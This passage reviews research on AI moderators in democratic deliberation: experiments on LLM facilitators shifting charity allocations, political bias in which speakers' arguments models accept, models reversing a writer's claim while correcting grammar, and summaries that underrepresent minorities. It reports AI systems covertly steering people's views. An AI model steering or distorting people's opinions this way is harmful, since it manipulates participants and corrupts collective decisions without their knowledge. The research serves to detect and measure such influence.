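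Conflict needs different measures again. After the discussion, an experimenter could ask A and B to state each other's position, and have each judge whether the other got it right. The experimenter could also ask whether each accepts the other's right to keep fighting for that position, and check whether the written record includes the objections of those who lost. A follow-up six months later would help, because agonists worry about what happens to people after a supposed consensus, and a survey on the same evening can't detect that.

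The table lists the main experiments in this section by the standard that each serves best.

| Study | Standard | Effect | What it did not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindell and colleagues | Reasons and respect | Like-minded groups became slightly less extreme with rules and a human moderator, and more extreme without | Whether the rules or the moderator mattered |
| Trénel | Equal participation | A smaller gap between men and women with active facilitation | How groups do with no facilitator |
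| Alsobay and colleagues | True conclusions and equal participation | Everyone contributed in 61% of groups with an LLM and 39% with no help; decisions were no better | Whether a fact had the same influence whoever mentioned it |
| Córdova and colleagues | True conclusions | 56.5% of groups with AI agreed on the right answer, against 32.6% without | Decisions that have no correct answer |
| Li and colleagues | Reasons and respect | Index scores 0.31 standard deviations higher after talking to a chatbot than after a video | Moderation during a discussion, or whether the reasons were true |
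| Argyle and colleagues | Respect | Better tone and more respect for opponents, with no systematic change in policy views | Discussions among more than two people |

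## Whether moderators can guide a discussion without steering its result

A moderator that improves a discussion will sometimes change its result, and that is acceptable. Suppose the AI moderator invites B to speak, she explains about the clinic, and the residents add a shuttle bus to the plan. The moderator affected the result, but the residents changed their minds because of B's argument. Now suppose one resident suggests keeping three parking spaces for patients, and the moderator repeats "three spaces" in every summary until nobody considers another number. A resident proposed the number, but it was influential mostly because the moderator kept repeating it.

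A moderator steers a discussion when the moderator, rather than the members' own exchange, changes what the group concludes. The three spaces example is steering, unlike the shuttle bus example. Many real cases are harder to classify, because a moderator's prompt and a member's reply both affect what happens next.

### Human moderators who take sides

Some of the clearest evidence that moderators can influence a vote comes from a politics course at Yale in 2007. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland 2013) reports an experiment in which 107 students chose their own course requirements. The vote was binding, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment. They met in 24 groups of about five, each with a graduate student as moderator. Each group discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exam.

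Some moderators stayed neutral. Others, chosen at random, read out three short statements in favour of one option and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. The statements contained real arguments. Moderators who favoured three short papers said two good three-page papers might take less time than one eight-page paper. Those who favoured one short and one long paper said students could use the short one as a draft.

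With a neutral moderator, 83% of students voted for the three short papers and 17% for the long one. Moderators who argued for the short papers raised support for them by 14 points, and those who argued for the long paper raised support for it by 20.5 points. The evidence for the second effect is stronger, because support for the short papers could rise by at most 17 points and the 14-point increase was only weakly significant, even before Spada and Vreeland accounted for students' earlier preferences. In the exam vote, moderators who argued for the unpopular option reduced support for the other option by 19.8 points.

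Spada and Vreeland treated the votes as independent, although students in the same group shared a moderator and heard each other's arguments, so with only 24 groups the results are less certain than they look. But the moderators in the study had little freedom, and some complained that the script paralysed them. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, one of the two researchers watched moderators of public budget meetings interrupt and shout at participants. Some of those moderators warned that people who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects.

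The Yale students may have been persuaded by good arguments rather than by the moderators' opinions. The experiment can't rule this out, because the moderators gave their opinions and their reasons together. But the scripts for the two sides moved students in opposite directions, so how a student voted depended partly on which script her group happened to draw. That is a problem even though both scripts were truthful.

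Moderators can also influence a discussion without a script. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu 2011, first printed in 2006) examines a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers picked moderators at random from officials and civil society leaders, and some moderators led more than one group. According to Spada and Vreeland's summary, differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinions moved towards the moderators' own preferences. The researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups might have influenced the moderators instead. That seems unlikely, since the moderators would have to be both very persuasive and very easy to persuade.

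The evidence is more reassuring when moderators keep their views to themselves. Spada and Vreeland cite a 2009 experiment by Cynthia Farrar and her colleagues in which moderators expressed no opinions. Groups with active moderators ended up with policy views similar to those of groups with passive ones. Developers of AI moderators often prohibit them from giving opinions too. For example, Alsobay and colleagues barred theirs from recommending a city.

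### A neutral moderator that moved money

That rule may not be enough. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide real money between charities. Across two studies, 879 participants helped allocate $7,200 among nine charities. Each group had three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, members privately wrote down how they would split a budget, discussed it by text chat for five minutes, and then privately gave a final split. The more closely a group's members agreed, the more influence they had over the actual donations.

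The first study, with 204 people, compared three small, fast models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each had a one-sentence prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared three conditions:

- In one, the group had no moderator.
- In another, the moderator summarised what members had said and pointed out where they agreed or differed.
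- In the last, the moderator watched for a list of problems, such as a silent member or quick agreement without reasons, and responded with a question or a nudge.

The prompts told both moderators in the second study to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

Neither the summariser nor the problem-spotter made much difference to agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points during discussions with no moderator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the problem-spotter, and chance could explain these differences. More than half of the discussions with no moderator ended in complete agreement, which left little room for a moderator to increase it.

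But the moderators did seem to affect where the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less with the summariser than with no moderator, and 5.5 points less with the problem-spotter. The larger drop is about a sixth of the roughly 33% each charity would get in an even split. The Fund received only $838 in total, but the same shift in a city's budget would matter a great deal.

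Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the moderators often repeated splits that participants had proposed. If one member suggests an unusual split such as 60/30/10 and the moderator restates it, everyone else can start from those numbers. The team's reading of the transcripts supports this explanation, but repeating unusual proposals should raise allocations in some groups and lower them in others. It would explain a steady fall for one charity only if most of the unusual proposals for that charity were low or the moderators favoured the low ones. The explanation also fits the summariser best, yet the problem-spotter had the larger effect on the Fund.

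The problem-spotter stepped in most often when it detected agreement without reasons. Perhaps people were willing to support the Fund but found it harder to defend when a moderator asked them why. This is only a guess, but if it is right, asking for reasons could put some options at a disadvantage even if the moderator asks in the same way about every option.

Parisi and colleagues call the steering analysis exploratory. It made 18 comparisons, across nine charities and two moderators, and some would look significant by chance. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the results for the Fund (p < 0.001). A bigger concern is that the analysis compares final allocations. Each group discussed the Fund only once, so different people discussed it with and without a moderator, and those with a moderator may have liked it less from the start. Parisi and colleagues recorded everyone's initial allocation,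 so they could check this by comparing changes in allocation.

### Why satisfaction surveys would miss it

Participants in the second study preferred having a moderator. When they explained why, 141 of those who chose the summariser mentioned its recaps and coordination, and 90 mentioned inclusion, for example that it "made sure everyone was heard". Among those who chose the problem-spotter, 134 praised its questions and 106 mentioned inclusion.

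The transcripts don't show more equal participation. Groups typically sent 15 messages with no moderator and 14 with either kind, and the messages were about as unevenly distributed in all three conditions. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The phrase fits the people who gave inclusion as their reason, but participants as a whole didn't report feeling more included. After each round, they rated whether they had felt heard at an average of 4.5 out of 5 with no moderator and 4.4 with one. Some participants may still have noticed a real improvement that message counts don't measure.

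In the first study, participants preferred the moderators that left them less room to talk. Gemini wrote an average of 539 words in five minutes, while the three participants in each group together wrote 116. GPT-5 mini wrote even more than Gemini. Haiku wrote 226 words, and its groups wrote slightly more than the others, but participants liked it least.

None of these ratings would have revealed the steering. Satisfaction with the outcome averaged 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions of the second study, although the Fund got less in two of them. Participants saw only their own group, so someone whose group gave the Fund 25% couldn't know that similar groups with no moderator were giving it 30%. Steering can also make people content with the result, because they now hold the view the moderator moved them towards. And the ratings may leave out the people who lose out. The women whom the Fund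 supports didn't fill in the survey, and B's mother probably wouldn't fill in the town's.

Asking people whether the moderator influenced them wouldn't solve the problem. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on disputed questions, such as the use of standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone, and others saw autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. The suggestions changed people's opinions without their realising it. Similarly, a resident could sincerely say she made up her own mind about the three parking spaces even if the moderator had influenced her.

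Surveys can still show whether a moderator is annoying or hard to follow. But a company that relied only on satisfaction scores to improve its moderator might not discover that it was steering discussions, and would have no reason to fix the problem. In the second study, people who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer having no moderator, so a company that listened mainly to the users who cared most might get even more favorable feedback.

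### Whose arguments models accept

A moderator that never gives an opinion may still treat people's arguments differently. Elbouanani and colleagues tested whether a speaker's politics affects how readily a model accepts what they say. In each conversation, a model gave its view on a political statement, then a speaker with a particular outlook argued with it, usually for five turns. Other models judged whether the first model had challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the speaker's argument.

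Some of the speakers' messages came from 5,376 real debates on Debate.org. In nearly 150,000 further conversations, a second model played the speaker. At first, these invented speakers chose which side to argue, so left-wing speakers often took positions that the other model already held. In a stricter version, the researchers assigned the positions, so left-wing and right-wing speakers defended the same ones. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted arguments from left-wing speakers than from right-wing ones, after adjusting for other differences.

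| | Compared with right-wing speakers | Compared with radical right speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Real debates | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| Invented speakers who chose their own side | 36.5 | 54.2 |
| Invented speakers who defended the same positions | 13.6 | 27.5 |

The gap shrank a lot when speakers defended the same positions, so much of it came from which side people took. But a sizeable gap remained, even when left-wing speakers argued for conservative positions. By the last turn, the models accepted 37% of left-wing speakers' arguments for these positions and 11% of radical-right speakers' arguments for them.

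The models also showed a political preference beyond agreeing with whoever spoke last. When given both sides of a real debate, they favored the left-wing participant in 61% of comparisons and the right-wing participant in 33%. The people who voted on the original debates were much more even-handed towards speakers at the political extremes.

These speakers defended the same position for different reasons. In one example, both oppose a tax increase, the left-wing speaker because it burdens workers and the right-wing speaker because the state is overreaching. The models may therefore have been reacting to the values in an argument rather than to the person making it. They may also have been reacting to its quality, although human annotators checked that the generated arguments were comparable. Researchers could isolate the effect of the speaker by attaching identical words to different political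 profiles.

A bias towards certain kinds of reasons would be a serious problem in a moderator. Suppose two residents oppose the street closure. One says it hurts low-paid workers who drive to their jobs, and the other says the council has no business telling people where to drive. A moderator with this bias might record the first objection as a reason and ask the second resident to give one. The models also accepted 41% of arguments from speakers who wrote simply and informally, compared with 51% from those who wrote like experts. Together with the dialect bias that researchers have found in language models, this could add to the disadvantages that worried Sanders.

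Training can change whom a model favours. Elbouanani and colleagues retrained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on Wikipedia articles and another on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI produces with AI. The copy trained on Wikipedia accepted left-wing speakers' arguments 13.1 points more often than right-wing speakers', while the copy trained on Grokipedia accepted right-wing speakers' arguments 1.2 points more often. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, favoured left-wing speakers by 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and by 0.1 points after training on Grokipedia.

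This lets developers correct a bias, but it also lets somebody add one, and residents would have no way of telling. It is also not obvious that developers should aim for a gap of zero. If both sides argue equally well, a fair judge would accept their arguments equally often, but in a particular debate one side may have better arguments. A moderator can avoid some of this difficulty by passing each objection to the other side for an answer, without judging whether it is good.

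All four models were open ones from the Qwen and Llama families, so the figures may not apply to the commercial models that towns are likely to use. More importantly, the models were debaters who had to take a position and respond to someone trying to change it, while a moderator mostly asks questions and summarises. No people heard the models' replies, so the experiment can't show that the bias would change what a group decides. But it does give developers a good reason to check whether their moderators question some people's reasons more than others'.

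### Groups without a moderator

One reply is that groups without a moderator aren't free from influence either. If nobody manages a meeting, a confident resident may talk for half of it, and others may agree with him just so that the meeting ends. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that people with more time or better organisation can also dominate public consultations. On this view, a town can't avoid influence, so it should compare the moderator's influence with that of whoever would otherwise dominate.

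The Yale experiment provides some support. Spada and Vreeland also randomly assigned some groups a strict rule that everyone must have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. In the first discussion, the rule raised support for the less popular writing option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator said. Students who preferred that option may have found it hard to be heard in open discussion. The rule made no clear difference in the exam vote, perhaps because hardly anyone held the minority view to begin with.

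Merely sharing out speaking time moved votes nearly as much as an openly biased moderator did, which suggests that it can affect the result. But treating the open discussions as the neutral baseline requires a reason to think those groups' votes showed what the students really wanted. The same problem affects the charity experiment. Perhaps the groups with no moderator gave the Fund for Women too much because one member in each kept insisting on it, and the moderator brought the amount closer to what most members wanted, but the experiment can't show whether that happened.

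The reply is right that a difference from unmoderated groups doesn't by itself show that a moderator did harm. But a loud resident's influence differs from a moderator's in three important ways. Everyone can see that the resident is arguing for his side, and they can argue back. They may not think to dispute a moderator's summary, because the moderator is supposed to be neutral. The resident will also have to live with the decision, unlike the software. And the loudest person will favour the closure in one group and oppose it in another, so these influences partly cancel out, while a single model may bias every group in the same direction.

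The reply therefore works better for some interventions than others. A moderator that stops one resident from talking over everyone else reduces that person's influence without adding much of its own. But if it keeps repeating one proposal, it sways the group as the loud resident would have, and with more authority.

### How to test for steering

A test for steering needs to distinguish it from learning. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* argues that it seems beneficial when people change their views because an AI gave them accurate information. Developers therefore can't solve the problem of steering by keeping everyone's opinions unchanged. If researchers rewarded models for doing that, the models might prevent people from changing their minds even when they wanted to.

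When a task has a correct answer, like the hiring task that Córdova and colleagues used, researchers can check whether a moderator brings groups closer to that answer. The street debate has no correct answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing AI's influence with that of a process people already trust, and uses Fishkin's Deliberative Polling as that process.

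In one experiment, 4,088 Americans each had a conversation with one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers compared how opinions changed on 65 proposals with how they had changed in four earlier Deliberative Polls. Conversations about policy tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had, while conversations about travel did not. But opinions had become more alike in the polls, whereas they became slightly more spread out after the conversations with AI.

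This is a sensible way to spot a model whose influence is badly out of line, and it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which opinions are right. But Hewitt and colleagues accept that AI could produce the same changes as a Deliberative Poll by a very different route. A small push in one political direction could also go unnoticed if the results broadly match across many proposals. The polls themselves may also involve some steering. Spada and Vreeland suspect that professional moderators, often trained in conflict resolution, may unintentionally lead people away from polarised views. The conversations were also one-to-one, so the experiment doesn't cover how a moderator can influence a group, such as by repeating one member's proposal to the others.

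A more direct test would change the moderator while keeping the information the same. Researchers could randomly assign similar groups of residents to four conditions. In the first, groups have no moderator. In the second, they also have no moderator but read a sheet with all the facts and arguments from earlier moderated discussions. In the third and fourth, the moderators have identical instructions but are built on two models with different political leanings. The table gives invented figures for support of the closure after the discussion.

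| | If people learned | If the moderator steered them |
|---|---|---|
| No moderator | 60% | 60% |
| Information sheet, no moderator | 51% | 59% |
| Moderator built on the first model | 50% | 50% |
| Moderator built on the second model | 51% | 66% |

In the first column, support falls by about the same amount wherever people get the information, so the information probably explains the change. In the second, the sheet has almost no effect, and the result depends on which model the group got, just as the Yale students' votes depended on the script.

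All four models in Elbouanani and colleagues' study favoured left-wing speakers, so two of them might steer groups in the same direction and appear to pass the test. Researchers could avoid this by retraining copies of one model on different texts, as that study did. They would first need to check that both moderators bring the same facts into the discussion, because otherwise the groups might differ only in what they had learned.

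Real results would probably be less tidy than the table. Hearing B describe her mother's day may change people's minds more than reading about it on a sheet, and Young would have called that learning. If opinions shifted further in both moderated conditions than in the sheet condition, but in the same direction, researchers would have to read the transcripts to see whether the shifts came after B spoke or after the moderator repeated someone's proposal. They could also have the software withhold some summaries at random. If the first number anyone mentioned became the group's choice more often when the moderator had repeated it, the repetition would be the likely cause.

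Researchers could also ask people to vote again in private a few weeks later, after reading the best arguments against what their group decided. Opinions that rest on good reasons should change less often than opinions that rest on a repeated number. Some people would change their votes for other reasons, such as forgetting what they learned, so the groups with no moderator should vote again too, for comparison.

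A single town couldn't run this test. If groups' final support for the closure typically differs from the average by 20 points, researchers would need about 210 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point shift. Developers or large platforms would therefore have to do the testing. The Stanford platform's biggest event had just enough rooms for four conditions of that size.

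Towns can still take some of the precautions that Spada and Vreeland recommend for human moderators. They suggest using several moderators with different views, assigning them at random, and warning participants that a moderator may influence them. A town could randomly assign each room an AI moderator built on one of several models. If all the rooms using one model supported the closure and all the rooms using another opposed it, the town would have good reason to hold another discussion before it voted.

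## Whether AI moderation makes people's views more alike

People who worry that AI will make discussion more uniform may mean any of four changes. Each has to be measured separately, and people with different standards of good argument would object to different changes.

| What becomes more alike | How researchers can measure it | Who would count it as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Members' positions | The spread of opinions in a group before and after it talks | Agonists, if agreement hides a conflict; most others only if people gave in without good reason |
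| The arguments people raise | The number of distinct arguments in the transcript | Nearly everyone, especially people who want groups to reach true conclusions |
| Ways of speaking | How easily software can tell writers apart, or how similar their texts are | Above all, people who share Young's view of stories and rhetoric |
| The conclusions of separate groups | Whether groups with the same moderator all move in one direction | Everyone, unless the groups moved because they learned the same facts |

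These changes can happen separately. A and B might both come to support a shuttle bus after a discussion that covered more arguments than usual. Or a moderator might polish everyone's messages until they sound alike, while A and B still disagree as much as before.

### The human baseline

Discussion can make people's views more alike even without AI. In 2022, Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn measured this effect in 21 of Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, in which 5,736 people took part in 372 lightly moderated groups. The data covered 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. The researchers scored opinions from 0 to 1 and looked for three changes that critics of deliberation often predict.

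| Change | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization: opinions in the group become less spread out | 59.5% | The standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| Polarization: the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale | 45.4% | The average moved 0.022 the other way |
| Domination: the average moves towards where men, better-educated or richer members started | 44.7% to 48.5% | From 0.015 away from them to 0.008 towards them |

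The fall in spread is tiny. In a group of twenty, two people near opposite ends could cause a slightly larger fall by each moving a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Participants changed their views by about a fifth of the scale on average, but they didn't all move towards each other.

Luskin and his co-authors argue that pressure to conform would have produced much stronger convergence, so people were probably weighing the arguments. *Beyond Polarization* gives this some support by linking changes of opinion to the uptake of well-reasoned arguments. The result fits poorly with Sanders's expectation that advantaged people would get their way. But it measures only how opinions changed. If a group ignored B's point about the clinic and nobody's opinion moved, any domination would be missing from the figures.

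The baseline also applies only to groups that, like those in Deliberative Polls, don't have to agree. Groups that have to agree will probably converge more, whoever moderates them. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, members earned a bonus only if they all chose the right candidate, and the Habermas Machine searches for statements that members will endorse. Anyone who compared those groups with the Deliberative Polls would attribute to the AI convergence that the task encouraged.

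### Telling good agreement from bad

A large fall in the spread of opinions still wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong. Two people might agree because they learned from each other or because one of them got tired of arguing. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which can help to distinguish these cases. It measures how well people's preferences fit their relevant values and beliefs, rather than whether they agree.

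Participants fill in a private survey before and after the discussion. They rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, such as "Everyone should be able to reach the clinic by car", and rank a few possible policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings. If the two correlations are equal, the pair disagree about what to do as much as they disagree about the considerations behind it.

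Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula for a whole group:

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

A perfect match scores 1, and most groups score between 0 and 1. The next table uses invented figures for A and B, who have ranked five plans for the street.

| | Correlation of considerations | Correlation of rankings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
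| After B gives in | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| After they persuade each other | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| After they work out why they disagree | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

When B gives in, she and A agree more than before but score lower, because they now want the same plan without sharing the considerations behind it. In the last row, A and B still want different things but score as well as they would have if they had persuaded each other, a result an agonist should like.

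Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, which discussed a road through a protected rainforest. Before the jury met, members agreed more about the considerations than about what to do with the road. The researchers blame this gap on misleading campaigns by both environmentalists and developers. During the discussion, members' preferences became more consistent with the considerations they shared, and the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. By this measure, their growing agreement was a good thing. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums in the study, though usually by much less.

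The index has two weaknesses as a test of moderators. Somebody has to write the survey statements, and if none of them mentions the clinic, the survey can't record B's main concern. The index also rises if a group conforms on considerations and preferences together. Niemeyer and colleagues admit this, but reply that people answered in private and that pairs who still disagreed became more consistent too. That is reasonable evidence against ordinary peer pressure. But if a moderator mentioned child safety in every summary, residents might come to care more about safety and therefore prefer the closure. The index would then rise even though the moderator had steered them, so researchers would still need a separate test for steering.

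Flechtner suggests using the index on the Habermas Machine. Its designers showed that members endorsed its statements, but members may have done so either because they had come to understand each other's reasons or because the machine had produced wording everyone could tolerate. Researchers could find out which by giving members the survey before and after they used the machine.

### Bots that add arguments

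A moderator can also make a discussion more varied. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* describes ArgumentBot, which Valeria Vuk, Cristina Sarasua and Fabrizio Gilardi built. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether health services should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the chat with a list of arguments that the researchers had compiled from a survey of 66 experts. It then randomly picked an argument the group had not raised and asked whether they had considered it.

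The researchers counted only the arguments that participants made themselves. In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, with 2,611 people, groups without the bot averaged 15.4, and groups with it averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers labelled it. The bot worked best as a moderator, and when it appeared as an ordinary participant, its effect on the number of arguments each person raised wasn't statistically significant.

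The bot normally introduced three arguments and the groups gained at most two, so people may just have been responding to what it had posted. That would still be useful if nobody had thought of those arguments. But in the second experiment, participants with the bot gave lower ratings for equal opportunity to contribute, and in most versions they also rated the discussion as less representative. The researchers suggest that the bot's arguments didn't always fit the conversation, and that people with fringe opinions may have felt ignored because its list left those opinions out.

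A bot like this could also make separate groups more alike. Suppose one group would have talked about the clinic and another about parking. If the bot tells each group which subjects it missed, both will discuss both. Each discussion becomes more varied, but also more like the other. This is probably worthwhile if the bot's list of points is complete. If it isn't, every group will spend some of its time on the same list and have less time for arguments that aren't on it.

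Without a list, a model would have to think of the missing arguments itself. *The Empty Chair* (2025) tested a tool that generates characters to speak for absent groups, but noted earlier findings that models are worse at representing minority perspectives and often caricature them. Flechtner reports a related problem in groups of five AI agents that discussed topics from real citizens' assemblies. Before the discussions, the agents' survey answers were only about a third as varied as human participants' answers. Answers from agents built on different companies' models were about half as varied as people's.

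Giving the agents distinct characters, based on real participants' answers, made them more varied than people, but discussion still didn't improve their scores on the Deliberative Reason Index. The experiments tested agents talking to each other, not moderators helping people, and the main ones used models from late 2025. Even so, the results suggest that a town should ask B's neighbours what is missing before using a model to simulate them.

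### Helping someone who disagrees

An argument may also be missing because the person who holds it is afraid to speak. Soohwan Lee and colleagues studied this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people in Korea into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Their instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bolder one. The junior also believed the seniors would decide whether to award a bonus.

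Every group did one task without AI and another with one of two AI systems. In half the groups, the AI regularly posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about these messages. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

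| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI made its own counterarguments, juniors didn't feel safer, but they felt less marginalised and had a better experience. One said it helped not to be the only person who stood out. When the AI relayed juniors' messages, they felt less safe than with no AI. One senior said in an interview, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The interviews suggest juniors felt less safe because they had to watch the group dismiss their opinions and couldn't defend them without giving themselves away.

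Relayed messages should still suit an agonist better because the objection is genuine, but the seniors in this experiment had no way of knowing that. A moderator could instead post, "One of you disagrees, and here is why", which would be safer for the dissenter in a group of thirty than in a group of four.

Only 12 juniors used each system, so the exact ratings are uncertain. The AI put more dissent into the chat, but the systems did little to change what the groups decided. Final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

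### Summaries that leave people out

A summary can leave out arguments that people made in the discussion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 LLMs summarise them. The models consistently represented minority positions less well than others.

The researchers couldn't have people check every summary, so they trained a smaller model on 3,600 people's ratings and used it as a judge. When they tested it on another 900 people's ratings, its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with theirs. That is too low to trust the score of any single summary, but the scores can still show a pattern across thousands. The next-best automatic judge, a general-purpose LLM, had a correlation of only about 0.20, so a town shouldn't rely on an ordinary LLM to check whether another LLM's summary was fair.

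Minorities did better with the Habermas Machine, whose revised statements gave their views slightly more weight than their share of the group. But its groups usually had five members, and each member could criticise the draft. If B's comment is one of 300, she may not see the summary before the council does.

Some evidence suggests that AI can also preserve variety. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulated lawmakers from six Swiss parties and had them discuss 12 proposals from recent popular votes. The resulting statements, though short, generally covered more of each party's range of views than its press releases did. However, press releases are an easy comparison because parties write them to look united. The lawmakers were also simulated, so the result doesn't show that real ones would have felt represented.

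### When everyone sounds the same

The evidence that AI makes people's language more alike comes mainly from studies of writing assistants. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several of these. In one, by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, people who wrote argumentative essays with a model produced a less diverse set. In another, by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to each other.

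Researchers can also measure how much an AI assistant obscures a person's writing style. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes training software to recognise people by their style, then testing it on the same people's messages after an AI has rewritten them. If the software correctly attributes 80% of the original messages but only 50% of the rewritten ones, the assistant has an "idiolect erasure rate" of 30 points. The rate also depends on the software and the texts, so it applies to a particular use of the assistant, not to the assistant in general.

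Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found changes in meaning as well as style. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to an LLM. Heavy use of the model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write, so the model didn't necessarily make them neutral.

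A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues compared students' own revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, with revisions of the same essays by three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students and the models worked from the same expert feedback. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that took the essays in the same direction, whichever company had built the model.

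This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. The model reversed the comparison, so that the disadvantages didn't outweigh the advantages, and deleted "perhaps". Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a resident who accepts a suggested rewording should check that it still makes her point.

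Personal experience seems especially easy to lose. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that people and LLMs wrote on proposed US regulations. Procedural points made up 60% of the LLMs' claims and 16% of people's, and 0.8% of the LLMs' claims drew on experience. If B asked a model to write her objection from scratch, it might write about the consultation period and not mention her mother.

These findings apply most directly to moderators that reword messages or write for people, since a moderator that only manages a queue doesn't change anyone's words. People who want moderators to ask for reasons might welcome some uniformity if it makes arguments easier to follow. Young would have minded it much more, because models often remove the anecdotes and colloquial phrases that she thought could convey knowledge.

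### One moderator in every room

If one AI model moderates every room, its biases affect all of them. Suppose 100 human moderators run one room each, and each has a bias that raises or lowers support for the street closure. If these biases are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, they mostly cancel out across the town, and the average bias has a standard deviation of 5/√100, or 0.5 points. If all 100 rooms instead use one model with a 5-point bias towards closure, the town's result is off by 5 points, and adding more rooms doesn't reduce the error.

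Real moderators aren't fully independent, because many have similar backgrounds and training. If any two moderators' biases have a correlation of 0.2, their average bias has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points with 100 moderators and still about 2.2 with 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to a town that uses several AI models. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles may expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one would. But if different companies' models lean the same way, as they did when they revised the students' essays, buying from several companies will help less than it seems to.

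Within one room, a model with a 5-point bias is no worse than a person with the same bias. Whether the moderator is a model or a person matters when a council adds up the results of many rooms. The council might also be more confident in a biased result, because 100 rooms that reach similar conclusions look like 100 separate confirmations.

This calculation shows what a shared bias would do, but it isn't evidence that moderators have one. The 5.5-point shift in the charity experiment was about the right size, but it came from an exploratory analysis and concerned one charity out of nine. The essay revisions show that models can push writing in a common direction, but nobody discussed or voted on those essays. ArgumentBot and the system that supported juniors did moderate real conversations, but those lasted 10 or 20 minutes, and the participants weren't making decisions that would affect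 them afterwards. So it is only an inference that a moderator in regular public use would make separate groups reach the same conclusions.

The closest evidence from real use comes from peer review rather than moderation. About a fifth of the reviews for a major AI conference in 2026 were written largely by LLMs. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave scores a point higher on average than human reviews. They also put less weight on whether the research was clear and important, and more on whether others could reproduce it and scale it up. Each reviewer presumably used AI to save time, but together they changed the standard by which the conference judged research.

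A shared model does have one advantage over 100 human moderators. If its developer finds a bias and manages to correct it, the correction applies in every room at once.

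## Who should choose the standard

A developer who can correct a moderator's bias in every room can also decide what counts as a good contribution in all of them. The town could leave that decision to the developer, or give it to the council, experts in deliberation, the residents who take part, or the wider public. They would probably choose different standards, because they want different things from the discussion.

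### Developers and councils

Developers have a good claim to write at least the first version of the rules. They know what their software does reliably, and they can test a rule on many discussions before any town uses it. But residents can't vote them out, and a company that wants repeat customers has a reason to please its users. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, warn that users may prefer validation to challenge, so a moderator that satisfies them may make their discussions worse. They want developers to follow four principles instead:

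- **Agency:** AI should inform people's choices without making those choices or manipulating people.
- **Respect:** AI should help opponents treat each other civilly, for example by flagging offensive language and suggesting other wording, without suppressing disagreement.
- **Equality:** Everyone should have an equal opportunity to contribute and be heard, and AI should amplify marginalised voices.
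- **Augmentation:** AI should help citizens do the work of citizenship, not do it for them.

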